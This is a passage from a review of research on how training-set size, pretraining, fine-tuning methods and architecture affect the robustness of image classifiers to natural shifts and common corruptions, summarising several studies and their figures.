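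More pretraining data did not always help either. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave lower accuracy than pretraining on the smaller ImageNet on both animal tests and on tissue from the new hospital. A network may learn little about tissue from everyday photographs, however many there are.

Singh and colleagues also compared a small vision transformer with a ResNet-50 of about the same size. After pretraining on ImageNet without labels, the transformer generally did better on clean and shifted images. Without pretraining, Feuer and colleagues found the opposite. Pretraining seems to make up for the transformer's weaker prior, as in Tang and colleagues' tests, but in Singh and colleagues' case with only a few thousand labels.

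Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit. When Feuer and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and ImageNet, accuracy on shifted images fell by about four points for both the CNN and the transformer. CLIP can classify objects without training on the task, by matching each image to the class names. This way it scored 57.4% on Singh and colleagues' shifted objects, compared with 27.5% after they trained a new classifier on the few available labels. But its accuracy on tissue slides was close to chance, so avoiding the labels doesn't work for every task.

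### Remedies that work at one data size and fail at another

Singh and colleagues then tested methods designed to make pretrained networks more robust. LP-FT trains the final classifier first and the rest of the network afterwards. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning. Model Soups averages the weights of several networks fine-tuned with different settings. None of these methods changes the architecture, but the experiments test an assumption common in architecture studies, that a benefit measured with plenty of data will also appear with little.

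On tissue slides, the methods often didn't improve robustness when there was less training data. With all 302,436 training images, the three methods raised MSN's accuracy at the new hospital by 7.5 to 12.7 points, but with 15,000 images, none of them improved it. On the animal photographs, the methods often failed to make MSN more robust even with all the data.

On ImageNet, by contrast, all three methods lowered MSN's accuracy on shifted images by 0.6 to 10.6 points with the full training set, but mostly improved its robustness with few labels. Scarce data therefore doesn't weaken every method, but a result at one training-set size is weak evidence about results at another.

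Only WiSE-FT combined with CLIP improved robustness on all three datasets at every size, and it needed a different mixing weight on the tissue dataset. The measure of robustness was also less reliable on tissue. Singh and colleagues used networks trained on both small and full datasets to fit a baseline that predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on clean data. The baseline explained 94% of the variation on ImageNet and 96% on the animal photographs, but only 50% on tissue. For tissue, they therefore prioritized the plain change in accuracy at the new hospital.

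### More images and common corruptions

The natural-shift studies do not show whether the same trends hold for noise and blur. Djolonga and colleagues included ImageNet-C in their tests, along with natural shifts and video frames. They pretrained a ResNet-50 and a much larger ResNet on five amounts of data, from 1.28 million to 13 million images. For each amount, they used five training lengths, from about 113,000 to 1.1 million weight updates, and then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet.

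Training with every combination of dataset size and training length separates the effect of more images from the effect of more updates. Kocsis and colleagues' learning curves on CIFAR-10-C and Qian and colleagues' tests of anti-aliasing do not separate these effects. In the larger ResNet, going from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest dataset and longest training reduced errors on the robustness tests by 20% to 30%. For example, an error rate of 60% would fall to between 42% and 48%. The reduction was smallest on one set of video frames.

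For a fixed number of updates, training on more images always improved results. Increasing the number of updates from 457,000 to 1.12 million made results worse unless the network was trained on all 13 million images in ImageNet-21k, and the researchers suspect overfitting. This result makes it more plausible that long training contributed to the loss of noise robustness in Kocsis and colleagues' networks, though their training sets were hundreds of times smaller.

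Replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger ResNet reduced errors by a further 5% to 20%, and the benefit generally grew with more data and longer training. The Feature Refiner, by contrast, helped most when labels were scarce. An architectural change can therefore become more or less useful as data increases, depending on what it adds. The larger ResNet has twice as many layers and is three times as wide, so the experiment doesn't show whether depth, width or extra computation reduced the errors.

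Training on more data improved accuracy on the shifted tests far more than on ImageNet's validation images, so better clean accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gain on the shifted tests. However, larger collections are usually also more varied, and may include more photographs that are already blurred or compressed.

Some of the gain may come from invariances that the networks learned from the additional images. The researchers pasted 614 objects onto 867 backgrounds and varied each object's position, angle and size. As pretraining data increased, accuracy varied less with each of these factors, especially in the larger network. The networks learned from examples some of the invariances that symmetry-based designs build in.

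### Robustness and learning from 1,000 images

Djolonga and colleagues also compared robustness with data efficiency across 39 pretrained networks. They fine-tuned each network on 19 new tasks, including some that involved medical scans, satellite pictures or counting objects, with 1,000 labelled images per task. They compared each network's average accuracy on these tasks with its average on the robustness tests.

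Networks that learned well from 1,000 images were usually more robust (correlation 0.73). But both scores were higher for networks with better accuracy on ImageNet. When the researchers subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12, so most of the apparent link came from general accuracy.

This evidence bears directly on the question for images, but it has three weaknesses. The robustness score averages results on common corruptions with results on natural shifts and video, which may respond differently. The networks also differ in architecture, size and pretraining at once. Finally, subtracting clean accuracy assumes that each extra point of clean accuracy comes with one extra point of robustness, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

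In their comparison, Djolonga and colleagues give group normalisation as an example of an architectural choice that affects learning on new tasks but is unrelated to robustness. Group normalisation is an alternative to batch normalisation that rescales the features of each image separately. Djolonga and colleagues cite earlier work in which group normalisation, with a matching adjustment to the weights, did better on new tasks.

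### Recent comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot accuracy on corrupted images against training-set size for several architectures. The closest is *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which compares 36 published models pretrained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Despite its title, its six kinds of test include ImageNet-C, random perturbations, geometric masks and artistic renditions.

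For each model, the researchers measured the share of correctly classified images that it got wrong after the alteration. Averaged over the six kinds of test, the fitted trend for a model pretrained on $x$ images is

$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x$$

This gives a failure rate of about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, a drop of about 13 points for 18,000 times as much data. In a separate fit, a model with ten times as many weights also had a failure rate about 13 points lower.

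Neither figure separates the effect of data from that of model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59). DINOv2 had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, narrowly beating models trained on about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that careful selection of images matters more than their number. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, and therefore the same size, those pretrained on larger datasets were almost always more robust.

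An older study, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to testing whether one architectural change improves both data efficiency and corruption robustness. It fine-tuned CNNs, transformers and mixers on 10 images per class, 100 images per class and full datasets, and included corrupted copies of the datasets as synthetic shifts. But the networks were pretrained, so the design measures how well each one adapts to a new task. Training the same architectures from scratch at those three sizes would remove the influence of pretraining.
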